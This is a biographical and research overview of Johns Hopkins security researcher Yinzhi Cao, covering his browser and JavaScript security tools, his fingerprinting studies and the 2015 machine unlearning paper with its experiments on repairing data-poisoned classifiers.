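# Yinzhi Cao: career and research in web security and machine learning security

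## Who is Yinzhi Cao, and where has he worked?

Yinzhi Cao is an associate professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore and the technical director of the university's Information Security Institute. He studies how websites, browsers, smartphone apps and machine learning systems fail under attack. Outside web security, he is known mainly for a 2015 paper with Junfeng Yang of Columbia University. It introduced the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model, ideally without retraining it from scratch. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which gave it a Test of Time Award in 2025 for its lasting influence.

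The dates of Cao's career come mostly from the 2025 version of his own CV. A CV he wrote as a doctoral student gives the same dates up to 2013. Bibliographic databases and co-authors' homepages confirm some of the rest.

### Tsinghua and Northwestern, 2004 to 2014

Cao studied electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2004 to 2008, and spent the last year as a research assistant to Lin Zhang. In September 2008 he moved to Northwestern University, just outside Chicago, for a doctorate in computer science under Yan Chen, which he finished in June 2014. Cao lists his dissertation in *Yinzhi Cao's Publications* as *Protecting Client Browsers with a Principal-based Approach*.

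Early browsers showed static pages, but a modern page consists of one or more programs. When someone opens a news site, the browser downloads and runs JavaScript, the web's main programming language, from the newspaper, its advertisers, the firms that count its visitors and perhaps a social network whose button sits under the article. The reader did not choose this code and cannot inspect it before it runs. In *The Multi-Principal OS Construction of the Gazelle Web Browser*, Wang, Grier and colleagues (2009) argued that browsers had become something like operating systems, in which sites that distrust one another share the same resources. They also argued that no browser yet had an operating system's exclusive control over protecting those resources.

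A "principal", in this vocabulary, is an isolated container inside the browser for the code and data that belong together. Cao, in *Research Statement*, an account of the thesis work from his last years at Northwestern, compares the container to a bottle and the web content to the liquid, and splits the research into three problems:

- Making the bottle strong. Virtual Browser ran other companies' JavaScript inside a simulated browser within the real one. WebShield moved the risky computation off the user's machine altogether, to a server standing between the user and the website.
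- Deciding what goes into it. PathCutter put text and code written by users of a social network into a container of their own. A malicious script hidden in a post could still hit one reader, but it could no longer spread from that reader to the next.
- Connecting two bottles. Someone who logs in to a newspaper with a Facebook account needs the two sites to talk to each other, and Cao worked on secret labels for the containers and on a protected channel between them.

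He did not consider any of the three fully solved. A stronger container slows the browser, and so do smaller containers, because they have to exchange more messages.

Cao found new collaborators during two summers away from Northwestern. From May to August 2011 he worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, with Phillip Porras and Vinod Yegneswaran, who became his co-authors on PathCutter. From June to September 2013 he was at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with Giovanni Vigna and Christopher Kruegel. With them he wrote EdgeMiner, a tool for studying Android apps and a good example of the method he uses in most of his later work.

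The method is program analysis, which automatically examines software, by reading its code or running it, to find out how it can behave. For example, a shop's website might copy whatever a visitor types in the search box into a database command. An analyser that reads the code follows the typed text through each variable and function to the command, and raises an alarm if nothing along the way checks it. Such a tool can in principle cover every path through the program, but some of its alarms will be about paths that could never occur. An analyser that runs the program feeds it marked text and tracks where the marks appear. It reports only things that really happened, but it misses whatever the test run did not reach.

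EdgeMiner addressed a gap in the first approach. An Android app often gives the operating system code to call later, for instance when the user presses a button. The app's code doesn't show that call, so an analyser that reads only the app misses the link. EdgeMiner extracted these links from Android's framework code so that other analysers could use them.

By Cao's account, the telecommunications company Huawei adopted two detectors from his doctoral work, JShield for web pages that attack the visitor's browser and MPScan for malicious PDF files, and he and his co-authors filed a US patent application on the underlying technique.

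### Columbia and Lehigh, 2014 to 2018

In August 2014 Cao went to Columbia University in New York for a postdoctoral year with Junfeng Yang. He had not published on machine learning before, but his work that year led to the unlearning paper.

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, until its outputs fit the examples as well as possible. In a very simple spam filter, the parameters are little more than word counts. Suppose the filter trains on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and "refund" occurs in 100 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The filter will treat the word as ten-to-one evidence of spam. A fraudster then sends 90 harmless-looking messages containing "refund", and the recipients mark them as legitimate. After the next round of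 training, the word occurs in 10% of the spam and about 9% of the legitimate mail (100 messages out of 1,090). It now carries almost no weight, so the fraudulent messages are more likely to get through.

This is data pollution, which researchers now usually call data poisoning. An attacker plants crafted samples in training data so that the resulting model makes errors. Deleting the 90 messages from the disk does not repair the filter, because its counts still include them. The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data, which takes a moment for 2,000 emails but can be slow and expensive for a large system. The same problem arises when data must be removed because of a person rather than an attacker.

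Between January and April 2015 Cao also gave a talk called *Enhancing System Security and Privacy with Program Analysis* at eleven universities and an IBM research centre, very probably as part of job interviews. In August 2015 he became an assistant professor at Lehigh University in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where he taught network security and operating systems.

Cao first drew press attention there with SafePay, a substitute for the magnetic credit card that he had begun at Northwestern with Xiang Pan and Yan Chen. It connected to a smartphone, protected payments against card forgery and worked with shops' existing card readers. SafePay won the best paper award at the IEEE Conference on Communications and Network Security in 2015, and the Chinese broadcaster CCTV interviewed him about it. He also kept working with Yang, and in 2017 their paper with two Columbia colleagues on DeepXplore,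 a system for testing neural networks, won the best paper award at a leading operating systems conference.

### Johns Hopkins, from 2018

Cao moved to Johns Hopkins as an assistant professor in August 2018 and became an associate professor in July 2024. He taught a course on web security there every autumn from 2018 to 2023.

Cao is based in the computer science department and is technical director of the Information Security Institute, a cross-departmental centre for research and teaching. The Maryland Tech Council's business directory entry, *JHU Information Security Institute*, describes it as the university's focal point for information security, assurance and privacy. FCW's *Johns Hopkins leads in cyber education* (2004) describes the institute's master's degree in security informatics, with teachers from engineering, arts and sciences, public health, international studies, and business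 and education. Cao's CV and homepage both list the directorship without a starting date. His homepage also lists an affiliation with the Institute for Assured Autonomy, a Johns Hopkins institute that works to make autonomous systems safe and reliable.

Cao appears to still be at Johns Hopkins in 2026. His profile on Researchr, a site that hosts conference programmes, lists him there alongside his papers for that year.

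He has collected most of the grants that American computer scientists compete for early in their careers:

| Year | Award | What the programme supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, 2021 | Amazon research awards | Academic research of interest to the company |
| 2021 | CAREER award, National Science Foundation (NSF) | Five years of research and teaching by junior faculty |
| 2022 | Young Faculty Award, DARPA (the US defence research agency) | Junior faculty whose work may matter to defence |
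| 2023 | Johns Hopkins Catalyst Award | The university's own early-career faculty |
| 2024 | DARPA Director's Fellowship | Further funding for selected Young Faculty Award holders |

The 2024 fellowship appears only on his homepage. Cao does not name the funded projects on his homepage or in his CV, so it is unclear whether these awards were for web security or machine learning. In the public project summary for another NSF grant, *Preventing Web Side-channel Attacks via Atomic Determinism*, Cao describes a plan to stop websites from learning private information by timing what the browser does.

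By mid-2025 four students had completed doctorates under him, and three of them now have faculty posts. Song Li, who began as a master's student at Lehigh and moved to Baltimore, is an assistant professor at Zhejiang University. Yuchen Yang went to Penn State and Zifeng Kang to the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, both in 2025. The fourth, Shujiang Wu, joined the security and networking company F5 as a researcher. Ten more doctoral students were in the group at that time. Muxi Lyu, who earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Johns Hopkins, credits Cao's mentorship for her interest in security research. She was second author, after Kang, on a paper that won a distinguished paper award in 2025.

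### What he publishes, and where

Computer scientists treat conferences much as other scientists treat journals. Reviewers judge full papers on a fixed schedule and the results appear within months, which suits a field where an attack can be out of date in a year. Hiring and promotion committees look for papers from the four most prestigious security conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (often called "Oakland", after its former location), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

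These conferences reject most submissions. The 2015 Oakland symposium accepted 55 of 407, including the unlearning paper, and USENIX Security accepted 100 of 524 in 2018. By 2026, one USENIX Security submission round drew 1,573 papers, and reviewers accepted 196 (12.5%), according to Tulane University's *Publications*. USENIX now limits authors to seven submissions per round, and its call for papers has a section on submitting machine learning work, a sign of how established the subject has become in security research.

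The dblp bibliography *Yinzhi Cao*, which runs to early 2026, lists 78 conference entries for him. Of these, 43 are full papers at USENIX Security (16), Oakland (11), NDSS (10) and CCS (6). Sorting all 78 by title roughly shows how his interests shifted. "Machine learning" here includes any paper whose subject or main tool is a learned model, and a few titles could be classified either way.

| Years | Conference entries | Machine learning |
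|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 11 | 0 |
| 2015–2019 | 14 | 3 |
| 2020–2023 | 29 | 9 |
| 2024 | 14 | 9 |
| 2025 | 10 | 3 |

Cao's co-authors also changed. Yan Chen co-authored all 11 early entries, and Junfeng Yang co-authored all three machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019. After moving to Johns Hopkins, Cao worked with a wider group on machine learning. Philippe Burlina, Neil Gong or both co-authored six of the nine papers from 2020 to 2023. In web, mobile and software security, his most frequent co-author in recent years has been Min Yang, with 11 conference papers since 2020.

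Cao published more on the web than on machine learning in 2025, the reverse of 2024. dblp lists eleven formal publications for 2025, including a journal article: six on the web, three on machine learning and two on drones. His 2025 CV is incomplete and overstates his return to the web, as it lists only six papers for that year, five on the web and one on machine learning.

At least five of Cao's papers are publicly listed as accepted for 2026, three on software and two on attacks on machine learning models. Researchr lists two of the software papers at a software engineering conference, one on security flaws in PHP web applications and one on using language models to translate C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Co-author Jiacheng Zhong lists the third, a large-scale study of a class of vulnerability in Python programs that Zhong, Cao and four others wrote for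 the Oakland symposium. The ACL Anthology's *Yinzhi Cao* page lists the two papers on machine learning.

Cao's work is also getting harder to sort by subject. In May 2026 Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), including Cao and Junfeng Yang, presented Neo, which combines language models with program analysis. It looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maintainers, in applications built from many small services in different programming languages.

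## What did his research on browsers and websites find?

Cao began his web research at Northwestern with defences against untrusted code. At Lehigh he studied what information a web page can collect about the machine it runs on. Much of his web research at Johns Hopkins has focused on tools that automatically search JavaScript programs for flaws.

### Containing untrusted code

A script that a website loads from another company normally runs with the same privileges as the site's own code. Around 2010, the usual remedy was to check or rewrite the script first, as Microsoft's Web Sandbox and Google's Caja did. But the rewritten script still ran on the browser's JavaScript engine, the component that executes the code, so it could exploit an engine bug that nobody yet knew to check for. Browsers also try to correct errors in badly written pages, so a browser can run a malformed line as a command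 after a filter has passed it as harmless. A filter on Facebook's servers once had this weakness.

In the 2012 paper *Virtual Browser*, Cao, Zhichun Li, Vaibhav Rastogi, Yan Chen and Xitao Wen proposed keeping outside scripts from running directly on the browser's JavaScript engine. They wrote a small browser in JavaScript, with its own interpreter, and ran it inside the real one. The real engine runs only the interpreter, which reads the outside script as text and carries out its instructions one by one. A few JavaScript functions, such as eval, could break this arrangement because they run text as code. Virtual Browser avoids them in its own program and, when an outside script calls one, sends the text back to the interpreter. Earlier sandboxes tended to ban or restrict these functions, although one survey had found eval on 44% of the sites it measured.

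The team tried 113 known tricks that exploit browsers' tolerance of malformed code, and none got a script past the interpreter. Sample exploits for 14 recorded bugs in Firefox's engine also failed.

Virtual Browser's design made it slow. It needed 480 milliseconds for 10,000 arithmetic operations, slightly less than Web Sandbox's 492, but the paper's own comparison rates both approaches as slow. Dropping a piece in a game of Connect Four took 18 milliseconds, too little for a player to notice, but Virtual Browser could not handle large animations. The site's own code could also still read and trust data that an outside script had tampered with, a problem the paper leaves to earlier work.

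PathCutter deals with malicious scripts that have already got into a website. In October 2005, a script on MySpace copied itself into the profile of everyone who viewed an infected page and reached more than a million users within 20 hours. A worm of this kind makes the victim's browser send the site a request, such as "add this text to my profile", which the site accepts because the victim is logged in. MySpace required a secret token with each request, but the worm could read the token from the page because the browser's same-origin policy only stops scripts from reading other sites' pages.

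Cao, Yegneswaran and colleagues added that separation in *PathCutter*. Their system divides a site into "views", such as one person's blog or the comment form, and loads each view in a frame that the browser treats as a different site. A script hidden in a friend's comment then cannot read the token in the form. The server also checks which view a request came from and refuses any request that view is not allowed to make.

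Cao, Vinod Yegneswaran, Phillip Porras and Yan Chen checked the design against five real worms, including the one on MySpace and another that had spread through Yahoo's email service. They studied the code and published descriptions of these worms but did not run them. For live tests, they used two worms adapted for the purpose, on the blogging software WordPress and the social network software Elgg. Both worms spread easily before the change, but neither spread after it. The change took 43 extra lines of code in WordPress and 25 in Elgg.

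With PathCutter, an Elgg page took 1.18 seconds to display instead of 1.14, about 3.5% longer. On a busy page with 45 comments in separate frames, the browser used nearly 30% more memory. PathCutter also does not stop the script from stealing the first victim's data.

### Recognising one machine in two browsers

Browser fingerprinting recognises a visitor by the combined traits of browser and device, without storing a cookie. Many of the traits that early methods used belonged to the browser, such as its version number and plug-ins, so a visitor could evade a tracker by switching browsers. Cao, his student Song Li and visiting student Erik Wijmans found in a survey that 70% of respondents regularly used at least two browsers on the same computer.

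Cao, Li and Wijmans (2017), in *(Cross-)Browser Fingerprinting via OS and Hardware Level Features*, looked for traits of the operating system and hardware beneath the browser. Their test page gives the browser more than 20 drawing tasks, with curves, shadows, transparent surfaces and textured cubes. The graphics card and its driver do much of this work, and cards differ slightly in how they blend colours or fill the space between two points. One 3D model differed by a single pixel between an iMac and a Mac Pro. The page reduces each picture to a hash, a short code that changes if any pixel changes, and sends the hashes to a server.

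It also collects the number of processor cores, some properties of the audio hardware and the writing systems installed on the computer. It detects the writing systems by checking whether a language's name appears in its own letters or as empty boxes. Cao modified some older traits to make them more reliable. For example, according to IEEE Spectrum, screen resolution can appear to change when the user zooms in, so he used the ratio of the screen's width to its height instead.

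Some traits change when the user switches browser. Video frames were the best of the drawing tasks at telling machines apart within one browser, but they matched across browsers only about 5% of the time. The server therefore ignores some of the tasks for each pair of browsers. The researchers used a tenth of the data to choose which combination to keep, balancing how many fingerprints are unique against how many stay the same across browsers. A single trait like "runs Windows" would be very stable, but nearly useless for telling machines apart.

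Over three months the team collected 3,615 fingerprints from 1,903 people, whom they paid through two crowdsourcing sites.

| | Unique, one browser | Unique, across browsers | Stable across browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 99.24% | 83.24% | 91.44% |
| Best earlier single-browser method (AmIUnique) | 90.84% | – | – |
| Earlier cross-browser method, without IP addresses | – | 68.98% | 84.64% |

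The 99% figure is for a single browser and is about eight percentage points higher than AmIUnique's. The across-browser figures are lower but more novel, since the only earlier attempt relied on the IP address, which changes when a laptop moves from home to office. All these rates would probably fall among millions of users, many of whom own the same model of computer. The study also didn't test whether a fingerprint lasts. *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting* (Luo, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 45% of users' fingerprints changed within a day, though hardware traits should last longer than browser traits.

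Hiding a single trait does little to prevent fingerprinting. When Cao's team removed each trait in turn, more than 99% of the fingerprints remained unique. Tor Browser, which people use to stay anonymous online, did much better because it reports standard values for most traits. Websites could detect only the screen ratio and some audio details, unless the user allowed a page to draw graphics.

The paper proposes virtualisation as a general solution, using a layer of software to make every machine look the same to the page. A complete virtual machine would do this but takes a lot of computing power. A layer inside the browser takes less, but its designers have to find every trait that reveals a difference between machines. Drawing in software instead of on the graphics card is not enough by itself. The team found 11 different fingerprints among 88 visitors whose browsers used the same software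 renderer. Cao returned to the problem in 2019 with Shujiang Wu, Song Li and Ningfei Wang, in a paper on making the browser's graphics programs produce uniform results.

### A clock that gives nothing away

A page can also fingerprint a browser by timing how fast it runs a piece of JavaScript. Timing can reveal private information about the visitor too. For example, a page can ask the browser to load a file from a social network where the visitor is logged in. The page isn't allowed to read the file, but it can measure how long the browser takes to process it. A longer time means a bigger file, and the size may depend on details such as how many friends the visitor has.

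Browser makers responded by making the clock less precise. Tor Browser rounded it to 100 milliseconds, and an experimental browser called FuzzyFox added random delays. An attacker can overcome this by repeating the measurement and averaging out the noise. Removing the clock doesn't work either, because a script can make its own by counting how often some regular event occurs.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic Browser*, changed what the clock measures. While something secret is going on, the script's clock advances with the number of instructions the script has executed, whatever the real time. A given piece of code therefore always appears to take equally long, on a fast computer or a slow one. The paper defines the property formally. If a script makes observations O₁ and O₂ when its own clock reads t₁ and t₂, the clock is deterministic if

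t₂ − t₁ = f(O₁, O₂)

for some function f. In other words, the script could have worked out the elapsed time from what it had already seen, so looking at the clock teaches it nothing.

Events outside the script are harder to handle. The browser loads a file in a separate thread, which runs on real time, and then notifies the script. The timing of that notice would reveal the secret. Cao, Song Li, Zhanhao Chen and Shujiang Wu therefore replaced the browser's queue of notices with one that puts them in a fixed order and adjusts their times to the script's own clock. The user still sees everything happen at normal speed.

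Their modified Firefox, DeterFox, reported the same processing time for files of every size. Tor Browser and FuzzyFox hid small differences in size but revealed a two-megabyte difference between scripts. In another test, a page timed a graphics filter on a small and a large image. It measured 17 and 50 milliseconds in ordinary Firefox, 19 and 107 in Tor Browser, and 192 for both images in DeterFox.

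DeterFox slowed the browser far less than Virtual Browser did. It was 0.63% slower than Firefox on the median JavaScript benchmark, and the median loading time for 100 popular websites rose by 0.1%. However, out of Mozilla's roughly 880,000 browser tests, it failed 1,502 that ordinary Firefox passed.

The paper's proof of protection covers only what a script can time inside the browser, not delays on the website's server or the timing of a user's keystrokes. Other researchers later built timing attacks that need no JavaScript, and DeterFox did not fully stop them.

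### Do advertisers really use fingerprints?

Banks and shops use browser fingerprints to spot bots and fraud, so a fingerprinting script on a website doesn't necessarily mean the site is tracking users. By the 2020s many surveys had found such scripts, and some treated each one as evidence of tracking. Cao studied the use of fingerprints against bots and fraud in a 2023 paper with Wu and two others on fingerprints from commercial websites.

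Zengrui Liu, Jimmy Dani and Nitesh Saxena worked with Cao and Wu on *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting* (2024), which they presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2025. They tried to find out whether advertisers recognise people by their browser fingerprints by recording what advertisers bid. On many sites, advertisers bid for a space on the page while it loads, and the bids pass through the visitor's browser, where a researcher can record them. Earlier studies had found that advertisers bid more for people they know something about, so if they recognise people by their fingerprints, a new fingerprint should change the bids.

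The team's system, FPTrace, first sent an automated browser to a series of sites about computers, so that the browser looked like a shopper with that interest. The browser then visited sites that auction their advertising space, using either its real fingerprint or a fake one made from another device's data. It kept its real IP address throughout. FPTrace also counted the browser's web traffic, including chains of requests in which companies passed data about the visitor to one another. With cookies in place, the team ran the test with the real fingerprint twice to see how much the results varied by chance.

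| | Cookies kept, real fingerprint (two runs) | Cookies kept, fake fingerprint | Cookies removed, real fingerprint | Cookies removed, fake fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 0.51 and 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Median bid | 0.25 and 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Highest bid | 5.45 and 5.52 | 10.02 | 5.80 | 5.92 |
| Traffic records | 313,094 and 318,208 | 109,802 | 124,543 | 119,673 |
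| Data-sharing chains | 888 and 895 | 421 | 624 | 632 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting plays a significant role in tracking and targeting. The left half of the table partly supports this conclusion. With a fake fingerprint, traffic fell by about two thirds and data sharing by half. The two control runs differed from each other by far less.

The results without cookies, in the right half, weaken that conclusion. A tracker should rely on the fingerprint most when there are no cookies, yet the fake fingerprint reduced traffic by only 4%, and data sharing rose slightly. The bids are also ambiguous, because the median fell, as expected if advertisers no longer recognized a known customer, but the average rose. The large drop with cookies in place may also have another cause. A site that receives a familiar cookie from an apparently different device may suspect a bot and show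 it fewer advertisements. According to the paper, sites may have detected its automated browser.

The unchanged IP address may also have made the result less clear. Luo and colleagues became customers of the largest commercial fingerprinting service and found that it combines browser traits with cookies and IP addresses. It also tolerates small changes. When they sent it 2,000 different artificial fingerprints, many received the same visitor number as another. Changing only the fingerprint, as FPTrace did, may therefore not show how much a tracker relies on fingerprints.

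Liu and colleagues ran everything on Linux and built their profile around a single interest. They also looked for cookies that came back after deletion because a site had recognised the browser's fingerprint. They found 378 candidates, but inspecting them by hand turned up no conclusive case. In announcing the study, Texas A&M Engineering stressed that people who opt out under European or Californian privacy law may still be tracked. The paper reports changes in traffic after opt-outs and infers only that some sites "might be" sharing data.

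### Searching for flaws in JavaScript

The best-known targets of Cao's search tools are flaws called prototype pollution. JavaScript programs store information in objects, which are collections of named entries, and most objects share a template called a prototype. When a program looks up an entry that an object lacks, JavaScript checks the prototype instead.

Suppose a library's program keeps one object for each member. Only a few members have an entry called "discount", and the program charges everyone else full price. If a badly written form lets a visitor add "discount: 50%" to the template that all the objects share, every member without their own discount will appear to have one, although nobody has changed their records. On a real site, the polluted entry might be a web address or a piece of page text.

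Such flaws are hard to find by following a program line by line, because two variables with different names can refer to the same object, and a program can reach the template without any line mentioning it. ODGen, which Cao built with Song Li, Mingqing Kang and Jianwei Hou, therefore analyzes the code without running it normally and draws a graph. The graph's points include the objects that the program could create, and its links show how they are related, such as one object being an entry in another. An analyst can then describe a type of flaw as a pattern and search the graph for it. For prototype pollution, the pattern is roughly a path by which outside input reaches a shared template.

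The team presented ODGen at USENIX Security in 2022 and used it on packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, typically on servers. Cao credits the work with 70 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The total is 180 zero-days according to a press headline in his CV, so well under half had CVEs by his count. His CV lists another 21 CVEs for a 2023 paper on scaling this kind of analysis to larger programs. These counts show that the tools find real flaws in published software, but not how many flaws they miss or how many false alarms they raise.

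Zifeng Kang, Song Li and Cao also searched for prototype pollution in the code that websites send to browsers. They examined one million sites and reported the results at NDSS in 2022. According to Cao's summary, they found 2,917 exploitable zero-day flaws on 2,738 sites, or about one site in 365. Ten of those sites were among the thousand most popular.

Forty-eight of the flaws let an attacker inject a script into the page, the most serious outcome he lists. Attackers could use 736 flaws to change cookies and 830 to change web addresses. Some flaws may belong to more than one of these groups, so at least 1,303, or 45% of the total, led to none of the three outcomes.

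A polluted template does no harm until another part of the program reads the false entry and acts on it. In the library example, the line that calculates the price does this. Security researchers call such code a gadget. It may be sensible code that is dangerous only in combination with the first flaw. Cao, Zhengyu Liu and Kecheng An published a 2024 paper on finding gadgets in Node.js software that generates web pages. In 2025, *Follow My Flow*, by Kang, Muxi Lyu, Cao and four others, searched for gadgets in the browser, again across one million websites. It extended the 2022 survey, which had started from the pollution, to the second half of the attack.

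*Follow My Flow* won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2025 Oakland symposium. Cao's CV mentions the award without naming the paper, but this is the only paper he lists from the symposium that year, and its first two authors match Lyu's account of the prize. Two earlier papers on web technology won the same award at other conferences. One, written with Lei Zhang, Min Yang and others, won at USENIX Security in 2022 and was about phone apps that host smaller apps from other companies and can confuse one with another. Jianjia Yu, Song Li, Junmin Zhu and Cao won at CCS in 2023 for CoCo, which searches browser extensions for vulnerabilities.

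## How did he and Junfeng Yang arrive at machine unlearning, and how does it work?

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao's best-known paper, he and Yang tried their method on four existing programs. Three of the programs had links to Cao's earlier research, and much of the test material came from his work on malicious web pages and files.

One was Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript whose algorithms Microsoft had adopted for Bing. Zozzle's code was not public, so Xiang Pan, Cao's co-author at Northwestern, rebuilt it from the published description. Cao and Pan had already used the rebuilt version in their 2014 paper on JShield, their own detector. Yan Chen, Cao's doctoral supervisor, had co-written another of the programs, a spam filter for social networks.

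Huawei supplied the malware, which consisted of 142,350 JavaScript samples for Zozzle, nine tenths of them for training, and 65 files for PJScan, a detector of malicious PDFs. Cao lists a talk on web security at Huawei in Beijing in March 2013, and by his account the company also adopted JShield. That contact may well have led to the data, and perhaps to the question of how to repair a detector after someone has polluted its training data, though this is an inference from the dates and the shared partners.

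### Why a system should forget

Cao and Yang use the term "lineage" for everything a system computes from a record. For example, an online bookshop's figures on which books people buy together are part of the lineage of each customer's purchases. Cao and Yang wanted systems to forget a record's lineage along with the record.

Privacy was one reason Cao and Yang developed machine unlearning. They cite an attack on LibraryThing, a book cataloguing site, in which researchers watched how recommendations changed and inferred six purchases per user with 90% accuracy. Security was another reason, because of data pollution. They also wanted to make systems more usable. A member of their lab had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". The lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after deleting the search from his history.

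Cao and Yang judge unlearning by its completeness and timeliness. Completeness is the share of test cases on which the unlearned system gives the same answer as a system retrained without the removed data. A wrong answer counts toward completeness if the retrained system makes the same mistake. Timeliness is how much faster unlearning is than retraining.

### Subtracting a sample

So that the learning algorithm doesn't have to go through all the remaining data again, Cao and Yang keep a small number of totals between the data and the algorithm:

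model = Learn(G₁, G₂, …, Gₘ), where Gₖ = Σ gₖ(xᵢ, lᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training sample and lᵢ is its label, such as "malicious" or "benign". Each gₖ is a simple function. For instance, one might return 1 for a malicious sample and 0 for a benign one, so its total is the number of malicious samples. The system stores the totals with the model. To forget sample p, it subtracts gₖ(xₚ, lₚ) from each total and runs Learn again on the new totals. Retraining without the sample would produce the same totals and therefore the same model, so the unlearning is complete.

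Zozzle's classifier, naive Bayes, needs nothing more than counts. Suppose it trains on 1,000 scripts, of which 400 are malicious. A feature F, say a particular kind of loop, occurs in 120 of the malicious scripts and 30 of the benign ones. The probability that a script with F is malicious is

P(malicious | F) = P(malicious) × P(F | malicious) / P(F)

The operator now wants to forget one malicious script that contains F. The counts of all scripts, malicious scripts, scripts with F, and malicious scripts with F each fall by one.

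| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(malicious) | 400/1000 = 0.4000 | 399/999 = 0.3994 |
| P(F \| malicious) | 120/400 = 0.3000 | 119/399 = 0.2982 |
| P(F) | 150/1000 = 0.1500 | 149/999 = 0.1491 |
| P(malicious \| F) | 0.8000 | 0.7987 |

The paper makes a small mistake when it updates P(malicious). It leaves the total at N, which would give 399/1000, although it correctly uses N − 1 for P(F).

Zozzle also selects its features before it trains the classifier, and the forgotten script may have affected that selection. It scores each feature by how many malicious and benign scripts contain it and how many don't. Unlearning updates these counts too, recalculates the scores, and adds or drops features as needed.

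### Learners that work in rounds

Many algorithms cannot calculate a model in one step, so they start from a guess and improve it in rounds. The totals they need in each round depend on the result of the previous one. Removing a sample can therefore change the first round and everything after it.

Cao and Yang start from the finished model, subtract the sample's contribution from the last set of totals, and let the algorithm continue from there. For example, k-means clustering sorts points into groups and moves the centre of each group to the average of its points. If ten points on a line add up to 50, their centre is 5. Removing a point at 14 leaves nine points that add up to 36, and the centre moves to 4. Some points near the edge may now be closer to another group's centre, so the algorithm has to keep running, but usually only for a few rounds.

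Unlearning this way is complete for algorithms that always reach the same solution, such as the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. K-means can settle on different groupings depending on where it starts, so Cao and Yang count unlearning as complete if retraining could have started from the adjusted model and reached the same result. This standard is generous because the deleted point may have led the algorithm towards a grouping that retraining would rarely find.

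Unlearning can be incomplete if the algorithm's rules would never allow the adjusted model as a starting point. It can also fail if the algorithm doesn't settle on a solution, or settles on one that no retraining would reach. Cao and Yang expected such cases to be rare.

### Results on four systems

The fourth program, LensKit, recommends films and books. The times below are for forgetting one item from the team's largest dataset for each program.

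| System | Unlearning | Retraining | Speed-up | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zozzle | 0.987 seconds | 26 hours | 95,000 times | 100% |
| Spam filter | 0.0215 seconds | 30 minutes | 84,000 times | 99.4% |
| LensKit | 45 seconds | 4 min 56 s | 6.57 times | 100% |
| PJScan | 0.156 seconds | 0.157 seconds | none | 100% |

To pollute Zozzle's training data, the team added malicious scripts with five unusual features that no benign script had. The detector learned to treat these features as signs of malice and gave less weight to the real signs. When the crafted scripts made up a tenth of the training set, the detection rate fell from 93.1% to 37.8%, and unlearning them restored it to 93.1%.

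Zozzle's speed-up is for removing one script. There were at least 12,800 crafted samples, so removing them all at the same rate would take about three and a half hours, still much less than the 26 hours that retraining takes. But unlearning takes longer as more data is removed, while retraining gets faster because less data remains. According to Cao and Yang, retraining Zozzle is faster once more than 63% of the samples must be removed.

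Unlearning sped up LensKit much less because LensKit stores a similarity score for every pair of films, and removing one rating means updating the whole table. Most users also rate few films, so retraining takes less computation than the theory assumes. Still, the speed-up grew from 4.5 times with 100,000 ratings to 6.57 times with ten million. After unlearning, an attack like the one on LibraryThing could recover nothing about the deleted rating.

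The spam filter's result provides little evidence about the new method because Cao and Yang could not convert the filter's decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, into totals. Instead, they used an existing algorithm for updating trees and fed it the polluted messages again with the opposite labels, which offsets the bad samples without removing them. Polluting 1.75% of the data had cut the detection rate from 99.1% to 17.6%, and this repair raised it to 98.5%.

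PJScan had so few files that starting and stopping the program took up most of the time, so the number of rounds is more informative. Retraining took 42 rounds, and unlearning took 2.4 on average.

### How new was it?

Methods for removing a sample from a trained model existed before 2015. Cao and Yang cite earlier methods for adding or removing data in support vector machines, including one that continued from an old solution, and for updating decision trees. The totals come from statistical query learning, a theory in which an algorithm can use statistics about the data but cannot access individual samples. Other researchers had already used them to spread nine standard algorithms over many processors.

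Cao and Yang claim originality for connecting the two. Earlier methods each dealt with one algorithm, while theirs works for any algorithm that can run on totals, and it covers feature selection as well as training. They also produced the first efficient unlearning methods for two algorithms, the similarity measure in LensKit and the one-class support vector machine in PJScan. Their claim seems fair, but the paper's more lasting contribution was probably to define unlearning as a general problem, with retraining as the standard for judging solutions.

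### Finding the samples to remove

The 2015 method requires someone to specify which samples to forget. Users know which of their own records are private, but the operator of a polluted spam filter may have to search half a million emails. The National Science Foundation funded further work with a four-year, $1.2 million grant, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. CPS-VO's *TWC*, a public project page, dates the grant from September 2016 to August 2020.

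In *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (2018), Cao, Yu and colleagues presented KARMA, which traces a model's mistakes back to the training samples that caused them. Users report misclassified emails, and an administrator checks the reports. KARMA looks for training emails that share many words with the misclassified ones and builds clusters of similar emails around them. It unlearns larger and larger parts of a cluster and counts how many of the checked emails the model now gets right. The count rises while KARMA removes planted emails and falls once it starts removing good ones, so KARMA stops at the first peak. The administrator inspects the result before deleting anything.

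The team tested KARMA with 95 attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, using a collection of 517,401 emails. The attackers either mislabelled emails or planted spam full of ordinary words, and polluted between 0.5% and 30% of the training data. KARMA found at least 98% of the polluted emails in every attack and brought the filter's accuracy to within one percentage point of its original level.

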